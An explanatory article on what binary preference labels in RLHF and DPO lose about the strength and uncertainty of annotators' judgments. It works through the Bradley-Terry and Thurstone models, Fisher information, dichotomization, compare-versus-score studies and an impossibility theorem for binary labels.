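# What binary preference labels throw away about the strength and uncertainty of human judgment

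## What does a binary preference label record?

Preference data record people's choices between responses written by a language model. Developers use them because most people can say which of two answers they prefer, but nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, then picks one. Training a model on many thousands of these picks is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as now one stage of a longer process that also includes imitating example answers and training on tasks whose results a program can check. AI judges supply many of the comparisons today, though Lambert reports that leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive asset.

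An entry in a binary preference dataset usually has three parts, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. The binary label records which response the annotator preferred, but not how much better it was, whether the annotator saw any real difference, or how sure the annotator felt.

### From a choice to a trained model

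RLHF usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. They sample pairs of responses from it, collect annotators' choices between them, and fit a reward model to those choices. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), the score of response y to prompt x. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

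Annotators supply choices and the reward model has to output scores, so the method needs a rule that connects them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the original form, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Paired comparison model* sets out, every object i has a positive strength πᵢ, and a judge picks i over j with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). If each strength is e raised to the power of a score, the formula becomes

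P(A chosen over B) = σ(d), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B) and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

Here d is the reward difference and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance that A wins, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on differences.

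To train the reward model, developers take d as the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, and minimize the average of

loss = −log σ(d)

over the dataset, where log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3. Its slope tells how hard each pair pulls on the scores. The pull is 1 − σ(d), which is one half at d = 0 and about 0.05 at d = 3. Pairs therefore do not all count alike during training, but what sets their weight is how badly the reward model currently ranks them. Nothing about how strongly the annotator felt enters the calculation.

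Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) solves the reinforcement-learning objective above for the reward. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a response equals β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The prompt term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, so the same loss, −log σ(d), can train the language model directly, with d now the winner's β log-ratio minus the loser's. Each training example is still a prompt, a winner and a loser.

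### Each choice is a noisy draw

The Bradley-Terry model gives probabilities, which assumes that a person might choose differently another time. *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, had offered an explanation for this in 1927. Thurstone had in mind comparisons of lifted weights, handwriting samples and children's drawings, where one observer gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions. In his account, an observer forms a momentary impression of a specimen's quality each time they examine it. These impressions scatter around a most common value, and the observer picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment. The more ambiguous the specimen, the more widely the impressions scatter.

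Thurstone took the scatter to follow a normal curve. Putting the logistic curve in its place yields the Bradley-Terry model, so the two theories are close relatives. They differ in one respect that matters here. Thurstone's full law has a separate spread for each specimen. If the impressions of A and B are independent, with spreads s_A and s_B, then

value of A − value of B = z √(s_A² + s_B²),

where z is the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to how often A wins. Suppose A wins 84% of the time, so that z is about 1. With both spreads equal to 1, the gap in value is 1.4. With both equal to 3, it is 4.2. The same choice frequency fits a small gap that people see clearly and a gap three times as large that they see through fog. The reward model's formula has no such spread for each response; it treats every pair as equally noisy.

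Thurstone also assumed that the observer judged each pair often enough to yield a proportion, though he extended the law to a group of people judging once each, provided that prejudice did not split the group. Preference datasets rarely have that many judgments per pair. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that these datasets typically contain a single comparison of any two responses, so the entry can be the same whether response A would win 55 times in 100 or every time.

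### Four pairs, one label

Suppose an annotator works through four pairs and picks response A in all of them.

- **Warfarin.** A user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks about ibuprofen for a sore back. A warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding. B recommends it without any warning.
- **Typo.** The responses are the same paragraph about Roman aqueducts, except that B misspells "receive".
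- **Canberra.** The user wants to know the capital of Australia. A is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and B is "Canberra is the capital of Australia". The annotator has to click something.
- **Database.** The responses give long, contradictory explanations of why a database loses records under heavy load. The annotator has never run a database and picks A because it looks tidier.

| Pair | Preference strength | Confidence | Likely choices of ten annotators | Binary label |
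|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | Very large | High | Nearly all A | A wins |
| Typo | Tiny | High | Nearly all A | A wins |
| Canberra | None | High (that they are equal) | Roughly even | A wins |
| Database | Unclear | Low | Even, or all drawn to the tidier one | A wins |

The warfarin and typo pairs show that preference strength is different from confidence. The annotator is sure which response is better in both pairs, but only the warfarin error could put somebody in hospital. Whitfill and Slocum use almost the same example, comparing a spelling mistake with dangerous medical advice. They argue that even perfect knowledge of choice frequencies would not be enough to measure preference strength, since people would pick the better response nearly 100% of the time in both cases.

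The annotator is indifferent between the two Canberra answers but has low confidence about which database answer is better. Ten annotators might split evenly on either pair. The split is harmless for Canberra because either answer will do. But one of the database answers may cause the user to lose their records, and an expert would have a strong preference that this annotator could not form.

The level of disagreement in a group doesn't reliably indicate how confident its members are. Ten people can split evenly over a political joke even though each is certain of their choice. On the database question, all ten could be guessing and still choose A because its neat headings attracted them. Their unanimity would then look like strong evidence of quality.

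Annotators sometimes judge pairs of responses that they cannot or do not check. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that its researchers did not expect annotators to do much fact-checking, and that annotators often preferred responses containing broken web links. Annotators and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The OpenAI project *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained its annotators much more closely, and they agreed with its researchers 77% of the time, though the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. These figures don't show how much of the disagreement came from each of three possible causes: near-identical responses, ignorance and taste.

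Survey research gives reason to expect that some answers will reflect no real opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of findings that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that the distribution of answers changes sharply when a survey offers "I don't know". In their own analysis of harm ratings, removing the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Those ratings used a 100-point scale, so the figure does not apply to choices between two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably do have real preferences when one response is clearly better.

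All four labels are ordinal, meaning they record which of two responses is preferred but not by how much. Cardinal information would also show, for instance, that the warfarin gap is a thousand times the typo gap. A reward difference of 2 is twice a difference of 1, but under Bradley-Terry these differences reflect the odds that a response is chosen, not how much better it is. If everyone prefers A in both pairs, the labels give no basis for assigning the warfarin pair a larger d than the typo pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) also describes standard labels as mainly ordinal, but argues that ordinary training picks up some preference strength indirectly.

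### Where the detail disappears

Some information about the strength and uncertainty of a judgment is lost because the interface never collects it. With two buttons, an annotator can record only which response they prefer. Asking them to compare more responses at once does little to change this. In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), annotators ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 ordered pairs, but it doesn't show how much better one response is than another.

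More information is lost when several people judge the same pair and a developer merges their answers. Majority vote produces the same label whether the split is ten to zero or six to four. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, developers currently train reward models to predict the majority label and filter out or downweight the items on which annotators disagreed most. The label therefore doesn't record the disagreement, and the most disputed pairs may be missing from the data.

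The dataset that outsiders receive contains even less information. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) report that it typically includes the prompt, the responses and the choice, often a timestamp and sometimes an identifier for the annotator, but usually not time on task, workload or breaks. They suspect that strain shifts annotators' choices but have not yet tested this. Because those records are missing, they propose looking for the effect indirectly, with an audit that researchers can run on publicly available models, though some of their predictions require developers' private data. Anthropic's 2022 project also cut detail when it assembled its data. Annotators could indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but the team kept only comparisons above the weakest level. An annotator who honestly gave the Canberra pair the weakest level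 would have removed it from the dataset. That is arguably the right outcome, but it also means that the remaining data contain no examples of two equally good responses.

The training loss is the last place where information about strength is lost. Anthropic's team had strength ratings for the comparisons it kept but treated them all as binary and gave them equal weight. Annotators on the summarization project rated their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the loss used only which summary won. According to Lambert, projects often collect graded comparisons, with answers such as "slightly better" and "much better", and then reduce them to a binary signal for the reward model. Asking annotators for more detail achieves nothing by itself if the developer still minimizes −log σ(d).

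### Why ask only for a winner?

The usual historical source is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons of short video clips. Annotators needed three to five seconds for an average query, and a whole experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Speed was part of the appeal, but the main reason for using comparisons was that Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. One person may score a clip 7 out of 10 where another scores it 5, and the same person may become stricter over an afternoon. Choosing between two clips avoids this problem because it needs no shared scale.

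They reported this from experience and did not measure human scoring. Their experiment on the question used a simulated judge with access to the true reward. On the robot tasks, learning from the judge's comparisons worked much better than learning from its scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither was consistently better. These results are evidence about what is easy for a learning algorithm and have little bearing on what is easy for people.

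Their label was not purely binary either. Annotators could answer that two clips were equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or that they could not compare them, which removed the pair from the data. Under those rules, the Canberra and database pairs would have been recorded differently. Later annotation schemes that force a choice dropped this distinction. The fitting procedure also assumed a 10% chance that an annotator answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is enormous. This assumption caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

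The arguments against absolute scores also apply less strongly to graded comparisons, which still set one response beside another. Graded comparisons may not take much longer than binary ones. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, and the annotators informally estimated that this took 6–10% longer than a plain choice. That seems plausible for text, where most of the work is reading the two responses. Part of the problem with scales does return, since one annotator may offer five dollars where another with an equally strong preference offers fifty. To correct for this, Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by the standard deviation of that annotator's answers. This makes generous and stingy annotators comparable, but it also erases any real difference in how much they care.

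## How much information does a binary choice lose?

A binary label can carry at most 1 bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A graded comparison with seven levels can carry up to log₂(7) ≈ 2.81 bits, almost three times as much.

The number of bits in a label is a poor guide to how much a reward model learns from it, because bits measure how unpredictable the label is, regardless of the cause. An annotator who tosses a coin for every pair supplies one full bit per label, but those labels contain no information about the responses. Training needs labels that narrow down the reward difference d, and Fisher information is the usual measure of how well they do so.

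### Fisher information about the reward difference

Suppose an annotator gives answer k with probability P_k, and write P_k′ for the rate at which that probability changes as d changes. The Fisher information in one label is

I(d) = Σ (P_k′)² / P_k,

summed over the possible answers. It is large when a small change in d would visibly shift people's answers, and zero when d makes no difference to them, as with the coin. Information from independent labels adds up, and an estimate of d from n labels has a standard error of roughly 1/√(n × I(d)).

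In a binary choice under the Bradley-Terry model, A wins with probability p = σ(d). This probability rises with d at the rate p(1 − p), and B's falls at the same rate, so

I(d) = [p(1 − p)]² / p + [p(1 − p)]² / (1 − p) = p(1 − p).

A graded comparison needs an account of how the annotator arrives at a level. The ordered logit, one of the standard options in the review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), supposes that the annotator forms an impression equal to d plus random noise from a logistic distribution. Thresholds divide the range of impressions into levels. An impression above the highest threshold becomes "A is much better", one just below it becomes "A is better", and so on down. Let F_k be the probability of an answer at level k or lower. It equals σ(τ_k − d), where τ_k is the threshold at the top of level k, and it changes with d at the rate −F_k(1 − F_k). Level k itself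 has probability P_k = F_k − F_(k−1), which gives

P_k′ = −F_k(1 − F_k) + F_(k−1)(1 − F_(k−1)) = −P_k(1 − F_k − F_(k−1)).

Squaring this, dividing by P_k and adding up the levels gives

I(d) = Σ P_k(1 − F_k − F_(k−1))².

With two levels and a threshold at 0, the formula reduces to p(1 − p). With three levels, it describes the Rao-Kupper model, an early model that allows ties.

If annotators could report their noisy impression as an exact number, the sum would become the average of (1 − 2F)² with F spread evenly between 0 and 1. That average is 1/3 for every value of d, and a scale with any number of levels cannot exceed it.

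### Close pairs and lopsided pairs

When two responses are evenly matched (d = 0), a scale with K equally likely levels provides information (1/3)(1 − 1/K²). This is 0.250 for two levels, 0.296 for three and 0.327 for seven, compared with 1/3 for an exact report. A binary choice thus captures three quarters of the information in an exact report, and adding a third level recovers more than half of the rest.

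How much information a binary choice loses depends on how much better one response is than the other. The table below uses thresholds at ±0.69 for the three-level scale and at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3 for the seven-level scale. The last column is the seven-level figure divided by the binary one.

| Reward difference d | Chance that A wins | Binary | Three levels | Seven levels | Binary labels equal to one seven-level label |
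|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.296 | 0.322 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.262 | 0.319 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.170 | 0.309 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.083 | 0.281 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.105 | 16 |

Binary labels lose little information on close pairs but most of the available information on lopsided ones. If 100 people judge a pair whose true d is 3, the standard error of the estimated d is about 0.47 using their binary choices and about 0.19 using their seven-level answers. At d = 0, the standard errors are 0.20 and 0.18. For a pair like the warfarin one, nearly everyone picks A, and a long run of A's fits a d of 5 about as well as a d of 8. The seven-level scale has the same problem when d is large enough. At d = 5, 88% of the answers are "much better", the strongest answer available.

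In *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models*, Han, Tang and Xu (2024) derived a formula for the uncertainty in an item's score that applies to a broad family of comparison models. The uncertainty depends on the total information in the comparisons that involve the item. In simulations with 2,000 items, they widened the range of true scores from ±1 to about ±2, which made more of the pairs lopsided. The typical error rose from 0.101 to 0.113 in the Rao-Kupper model, but stayed at 0.105 in a model where people report the size of the difference directly, with Gaussian noise.

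The rate at which annotators disagree can be used to estimate how lopsided the pairs in real preference data are. Two people who choose independently, each picking A with probability p, disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the Fisher information in a binary label. The average information per label is therefore half the disagreement rate, whatever the mix of easy and hard pairs. Annotators and researchers on Anthropic's 2022 project disagreed on about 37% of comparisons, which implies an average of 0.185, a little over half of the 1/3 limit. On OpenAI's summarization project the rate was 23%, which implies 0.115, or about a third of the limit. So binary labels lose more information on the OpenAI project, even though its annotators were better trained. These estimates are rough because they treat all disagreement, including differences of taste, as noise around a shared reward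 difference.

### The cost of cutting a measurement in two

The same loss occurs in dichotomization, the statistical term for replacing a measurement with a record of which side of a cut it fell on. For a normally distributed variable, a cut at the median keeps 2/π, or 64%, of the information about the average. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated that a cut at the mean reduces statistical power as much as discarding 38% of the cases, and that the loss grows as the cut moves away from the mean. *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference* (2020) describes the same pattern in disease mapping, where the loss is greatest when almost everybody or almost nobody has the disease. The equivalent case for preference labels is a pair on which almost everybody picks A.

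The size of the loss depends on the shape of the noise. A binary choice on an even pair keeps 64% of the information if the noise is normal and 75% if it is logistic. For a pair that A wins 95% of the time, it keeps about 22% if the noise is normal and 14% if it is logistic. Nobody knows which curve describes annotators better for very lopsided pairs, so the figures for those pairs are less certain than the figures for close ones.

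Medical researchers routinely accept this loss. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (Erik, 2026) describes a study by Erik, Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of 21,435 randomized trials, two thirds of which had a binary outcome. The trials with binary outcomes enrolled more patients on average than the others, yet had larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. Researchers seem to compensate for less informative outcomes with larger samples, but not by enough. However, the two groups of trials may differ in other ways, and some outcomes, such as death, have no finer measurement behind them.

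Ranking many responses at once also loses information. *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences* (2026) proves, for its own model of ratings, that turning a set of ratings into a ranking loses Fisher information about every parameter, even if the ranking keeps ties. Splitting the ranking into pairs doesn't recover that information, because a complete set of pairwise comparisons contains exactly what the ranking contains. The theorem doesn't establish how much information is lost.

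### What the calculation takes for granted

The table treats the thresholds as known, but in practice a developer has to estimate them from the same labels. If all annotators shared a few thresholds, estimating them would use little of the information in a large dataset. But *Models for Paired Comparison Data* notes that thresholds can vary between people. If each annotator has their own idea of "much better", some of the information in the labels goes into estimating each person's thresholds.

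The ordered logit also assumes the same amount of noise for every pair, and the typo pair shows how this can fail. Nearly everyone picks the response without the misspelling, so d must be large. The seven-level model then predicts that about half of the answers will be "much better" at d = 3, and more at higher values. Real annotators would mostly answer "slightly better". No value of d fits both the near-unanimous choice and the mild grade, because the quality gap is small and the noise is even smaller. A graded label would be very informative about such a pair, but inferences drawn from it with this model would be wrong.

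The most important assumption is that reporting strength adds no noise of its own. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, show what happens when it fails completely. In their model, the true difference between two items affects only which one wins. Given the winner, the reported strength follows the same distribution whether the items are nearly equal or far apart. This removes the intuitive reason to prefer graded labels. If one user strongly prefers item 1 and another slightly prefers item 2, binary labels record a draw while graded labels favor item 1, but in this model the difference in reported strength is not evidence that item 1 is better.

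They then rank items by averaging the answers. A strong win for item 1 might count as +4 and a slight loss as −1, while the binary version counts every win as +1 and every loss as −1. With enough comparisons, the binary average is more likely than the graded average to put the items in the right order. In the two four-level examples they simulate, their formulas imply that the graded average needs between 22% and 28% more comparisons to reach the same accuracy when two items are nearly equal.

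The result is correct, but the model is pessimistic. If strength is unrelated to the true difference, a method designed for this case would ignore strength and do exactly as well as the binary one. Binarizing does better only than a method that treats the strength ratings as accurate measures of the true difference. To motivate the model, Xu and colleagues show that large margins are rarer than small ones in basketball scores, film ratings and GPT-4's ratings of chatbot answers, but that pattern is just as compatible with margins that grow with the true difference.

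Their test on real data gives more reason to doubt graded labels, though it is not conclusive. They took film ratings on a five-point scale and, for each pair of popular films, used 70% of the users who had rated both to predict which film the others would rate higher. Counting wins predicted this better than adding up rating differences. But the target was binary, and a count of wins directly estimates which film most people prefer, whereas a sum of differences can favor a film that a minority loves. The experiment is good evidence against averaging raw grades to predict a majority vote, but it has little bearing on how well grades would estimate d.

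### Is it better to compare or to score?

Asking for numerical scores is another way to collect more than a winner, but scores may be less informative than comparisons. A comparison computed from two scores can't contain more information than the scores themselves, because of the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't add information about its source. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) argue in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that the theorem doesn't apply when people compare two things directly, since they don't first score each one and then subtract. Their comparisons may contain less noise than their scores.

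They tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Each of seven experiments had 100 workers, whom the researchers assigned at random to score items or to compare them in pairs. They then converted the scores into comparisons and counted the errors. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give these revised results:

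| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median task time, comparing | Median task time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
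| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was more accurate in six of the seven tasks and faster in all of them. The times are for whole tasks, in which workers saw the same questions either one at a time or in pairs, so they don't show the time per answer. The tagline and search result tasks are the most similar to judging chatbot responses. Comparing had slightly lower error in one of them and slightly higher error in the other. Neither task had a correct answer, so "error" in those two rows means disagreement between workers.

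Lower noise per answer doesn't settle which method gives better estimates, because each comparison still yields only a winner. Shah and colleagues worked out the trade-off with two Gaussian models. A score is an item's true quality plus noise with spread s_score. A comparison is the sign of the true gap plus noise with spread s_compare, which is Thurstone's law with a single spread for all pairs. With n answers spread evenly over N items, the best achievable worst-case squared error per item is

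scoring: s_score² × N/n

comparing: between b_low × s_compare² × N/n and b_high × s_compare² × N/n.

The constants b_low and b_high depend on how widely the true qualities range relative to the noise, but not on N or n. The two methods therefore improve at the same rate as data accumulate. Comparing is better if b_high × s_compare² is less than s_score², and scoring is better if b_low × s_compare² is greater than s_score². If neither condition holds, the theorem doesn't establish which method is better.

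That undecided region is huge. With the 2014 paper's constants, and qualities ranging from one noise spread below zero to one above, b_high is about 10,000 and b_low is about 0.00002. The matching rates are a real finding, but a developer couldn't use these bounds to choose a format.

For a single pair of responses, Fisher information gives a more usable boundary. Suppose we can collect either n comparisons or n scores, with half the scores for each response. If the responses are nearly equal in quality, comparisons give the better estimate of the gap as long as s_compare is below about 1.6 times s_score. If A wins 95% of the time, comparisons have to be much less noisy to do better, with s_compare below about 0.93 times s_score. This calculation favors comparisons because it counts answers and ignores reading time, and each comparison requires reading both responses.

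Shah and colleagues also checked the accuracy of the estimates on the three tasks where they could, pooling five random workers at a time. Comparisons gave a lower squared error than scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). Scores did slightly better for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358), where the two formats had been about equally noisy. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

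The distance result, the most dramatic of these, needs some caution. The 2014 paper put the error rate of scoring on that task at 46%, and the 2015 paper put it at 20%. Yet both report the same rank correlation of 0.085 between the pooled scores and the truth, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect order. Such a near-random ordering fits an error rate of 46% but is hard to reconcile with one of 20%.

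### When more binary labels are the better purchase

These experiments compared binary choices with separate scores rather than with graded comparisons, which may keep much of the accuracy of binary choices. If annotators pick the same winner whether or not they also grade the strength of their preference, the data-processing argument does apply, and a correctly fitted model can't do worse with the grade than without it. The remaining drawback is the time annotators spend grading.

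Whitfill and Slocum's annotators estimated that stating a dollar amount takes up to 10% longer. Suppose a graded answer also takes 10% longer than a binary one. In the idealized model, a seven-level label is worth 1.3 binary labels on an even pair and 6.2 at d = 3. Seven-level labels therefore give more information than binary ones for the same annotation time at every d, even though fewer are collected.

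However, graded labels easily lose their advantage on close pairs. Thinking about strength may make people's impressions noisier, including their sense of which response is better. If it increases the spread of the noise by about 8%, the gain at d = 0 disappears. At d = 3, graded labels stay ahead even if the spread doubles. Collecting more binary labels is therefore better when most pairs are close and grading distracts annotators even slightly, or when grading takes much longer than choosing. It is also safer when the developer plans to treat the grades as plain numbers without checking whether stronger stated preferences correspond to larger differences between responses.

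Shah and colleagues advise measuring the noise in each format on a few items with known answers before choosing a format. Preference data seldom have known answers, but a developer could show annotators the same pairs twice, weeks apart, once with two buttons and once with seven. If their choice of winner changes more often between the two formats than between two rounds with two buttons, the longer scale has reduced some of the accuracy that made comparisons attractive.

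## Can preference strength be recovered from binary choices?

Binary labels contain information about preference strength if people choose more consistently when one response is much better than the other. The Bradley-Terry model assumes exactly that. When A wins 75% of its comparisons with B, the reward difference has to satisfy σ(d) = 0.75, which gives

d = log(0.75 / 0.25) = log 3 ≈ 1.10.

A win rate of 90% gives log-odds of 2.20, twice the value for 75%, and 99% gives 4.60. The dispute is over whether these numbers measure how much better A is or only how reliably people pick it.

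### The case for recovering strength

An appendix to *ResponseRank* explains how ordinary training could pick up strength. Part of the argument concerns the loss. If a share p of annotators would pick A, the average loss on the pair is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)),

and its slope is σ(d) − p. The loss is therefore lowest when the predicted probability equals the true choice frequency. A reward model that exaggerates a 75% preference into a 95% one pays for it on the quarter of labels that go the other way.

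Most pairs have only one label, so their observed frequency is 0% or 100%. Fitting such a pair alone would push the score difference d towards infinity, because the loss, −log σ(d), keeps falling as d grows. But a reward model doesn't fit a separate d for each pair. It computes every score from the text with the same parameters, and similar texts tend to get similar scores. Suppose 1,000 different pairs, each labelled once, compare a response containing a genuine citation with one containing an invented citation, and the genuine one wins 750 times. If the reward model can't otherwise distinguish these pairs, the loss is lowest when it scores the response with the genuine citation 1.10 higher in every pair, which recovers the 75% win rate without a second label for any pair.

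Comparisons also constrain one another. If A beats B and B beats C, each 75% of the time, the two differences add up to 2.20 in log-odds, so A should beat C 90% of the time. From the order alone, we could predict only that people prefer A to C.

The evidence for this implicit learning is suggestive. *ResponseRank* points to the success of RLHF, which would be surprising if the learned differences were arbitrary. In its simulations, where the true values are known, the differences that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model learned were positively correlated with the true differences. The correlation held even when the simulated choices contained no noise, probably because the order of many related items limits how far apart they can be. *ResponseRank* also warns in its appendix that strength learned this way can be weak and noisy, and depends on the model's assumptions being right.

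In preference datasets for language models, annotators compare responses to the same prompt. Such a dataset may compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code, so it doesn't directly show how large the gap between two poems is relative to the gap between two programs. Putting all the gaps on one scale requires assuming that people's judgments are equally noisy on every prompt.

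### Consistent choices about trivial things

In Thurstone's account, a win rate depends on the gap in value relative to the noise, so the typo and warfarin pairs can have the same win rate if that assumption fails. Suppose that avoiding the typo is worth 0.2 on some scale and impressions of it have a spread of 0.04, while the warfarin warning is worth 100 with a spread of 20. Both pairs then have a d of 5 and a win rate of 99.3%, although one gap is 500 times the other. Such noise is plausible because people can all be sure that a safety warning matters and still differ widely on how much.

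Economists have studied the same distinction between reliability and value. In *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026) prove that three measures of how well a person handles a choice are unrelated in general: how consistently they choose, how confident they are, and how much they gain by choosing. Consistency and confidence reflect how often the person is right, but the gain also depends on what is at stake.

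A hypothetical proofreader and pharmacist both compare pairs of responses. In 90% of pairs, the better response scores 1 point higher because of its spelling. In the other 10%, it scores 100 points higher because of its medical advice. The proofreader always gets the spelling right and guesses about medicine, and the pharmacist does the reverse. The proofreader therefore picks the better response 95% of the time and the pharmacist only 55% of the time. Yet the proofreader's choices score an average of 0.9 points higher than the rejected responses, and the pharmacist's score 10 points higher. Confidence tracks the gain when every correct answer is worth the same, as in many experiments on perception, but chatbot prompts are not equally important.

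Pooling single labels also makes it unclear whether annotators' preferences are weak, or strong but different from pair to pair. When the genuine citation wins 750 pairs out of 1,000, annotators may have a 75% chance of preferring it in each pair, or they may be certain every time but prefer the other response in 250 pairs for reasons the reward model can't detect. The reward model learns a d of 1.10 in both cases.

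The recovered preference strength also depends on the assumed distribution of the noise. The logistic distribution is only one option, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that other distributions lead to different training objectives. If A wins 75% of the time in one pair and 99.9% of the time in another, the second gap in strength is 6.3 times the first with logistic noise, but 4.6 times with normal noise. *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) notes that inferring preferences from noisy choices alone requires some assumption about the noise distribution, and shows that data on how long people take to choose can replace that assumption.

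### Two developers with the same labels

Whitfill and Slocum turned the problem into an impossibility theorem. They start from a developer who has preferences over whole models. If these satisfy four standard axioms of decision theory (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), the value of a model π is

U(π) = Σₓ Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y),

which is the average reward of its responses to each prompt, added up over all prompts. A prompt that matters more to the developer has larger gaps between its rewards. The theorem states that no algorithm using only binary labels can find the best available model for every possible preference. The proof needs just two models:

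1. Let M1 and M2 give identical responses except on two prompts. M1 gives a better answer about a drug interaction, and M2 writes a better sonnet. Suppose that training can produce only these two models.
2. One developer runs a health service. For this developer, M1's lead on the drug question is worth 100 and M2's lead on the sonnet is worth 1, so M1 is the better model.
3. Another developer runs a poetry app and has the opposite values, 1 for the drug question and 100 for the sonnet, so M2 is the better model.
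4. The developers agree on which response is better for each prompt. Their binary labels are therefore identical, however many they collect.
5. An algorithm that receives identical data returns the same model to both developers. If it returns M1, the poetry app gets the wrong model, and if it returns M2, the health service does.

Choosing at random doesn't get round this, because at least one developer would still receive the wrong model half the time or more.

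A single developer can have the same problem. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, model A corrects a critical medical error, which is worth 100. Model B does better on two other prompts, but each improvement is worth only 0.2. B wins on two prompts out of three, yet A is better overall by 100 − (0.2 + 0.2) = 99.6. Bradley-Terry scores wouldn't help if people chose almost unanimously on all three prompts. With a score difference d of 5 on each prompt, B would still lead by 10 to 5.

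Losing information about preference strength matters only if training forces trade-offs between prompts. If one available model gave the best response to every prompt, binary labels would be enough to identify it. To see whether trade-offs occur, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out pairs during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than at the start. This is consistent with training sacrificing some prompts for others, though some of those pairs may have had labels that most people would dispute.

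### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that labels are noiseless and always identify the better response. If the two developers instead chose as Bradley-Terry predicts, with their values as reward differences, the health service would pick the better drug answer practically every time and the better sonnet 73% of the time. The poetry app would pick the better sonnet practically every time and the better drug answer 73% of the time. We could then tell the developers apart from repeated labels. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) make the same point in *Distortion of AI Alignment*: deterministic choices don't show whether a preference is strong or an arbitrary pick between equals, but many Bradley-Terry choices by one person would reveal that person's utilities, up to an added constant.

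Whitfill and Slocum write that their result covers RLHF and DPO, but it does so only if the noise carries no information about preference strength. A small change restores the proof. If the health service's impressions have a spread of 100 on the drug question and 1 on the sonnet, and the poetry app's have the reverse, every better response wins 73% of the time for both developers, and even unlimited repetition can't distinguish the two. The result therefore depends on whether noise grows with importance, which choice frequencies alone can't establish.

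The theorem also requires success under every possible preference, so it shows that binary labels can fail, but not how often they do. If a prompt's importance is mostly unrelated to which model wins it, the model with more wins across thousands of prompts will usually be the better one. The theorem doesn't rule out adding cardinal information from another source, as when a developer gives medical prompts ten times the weight.

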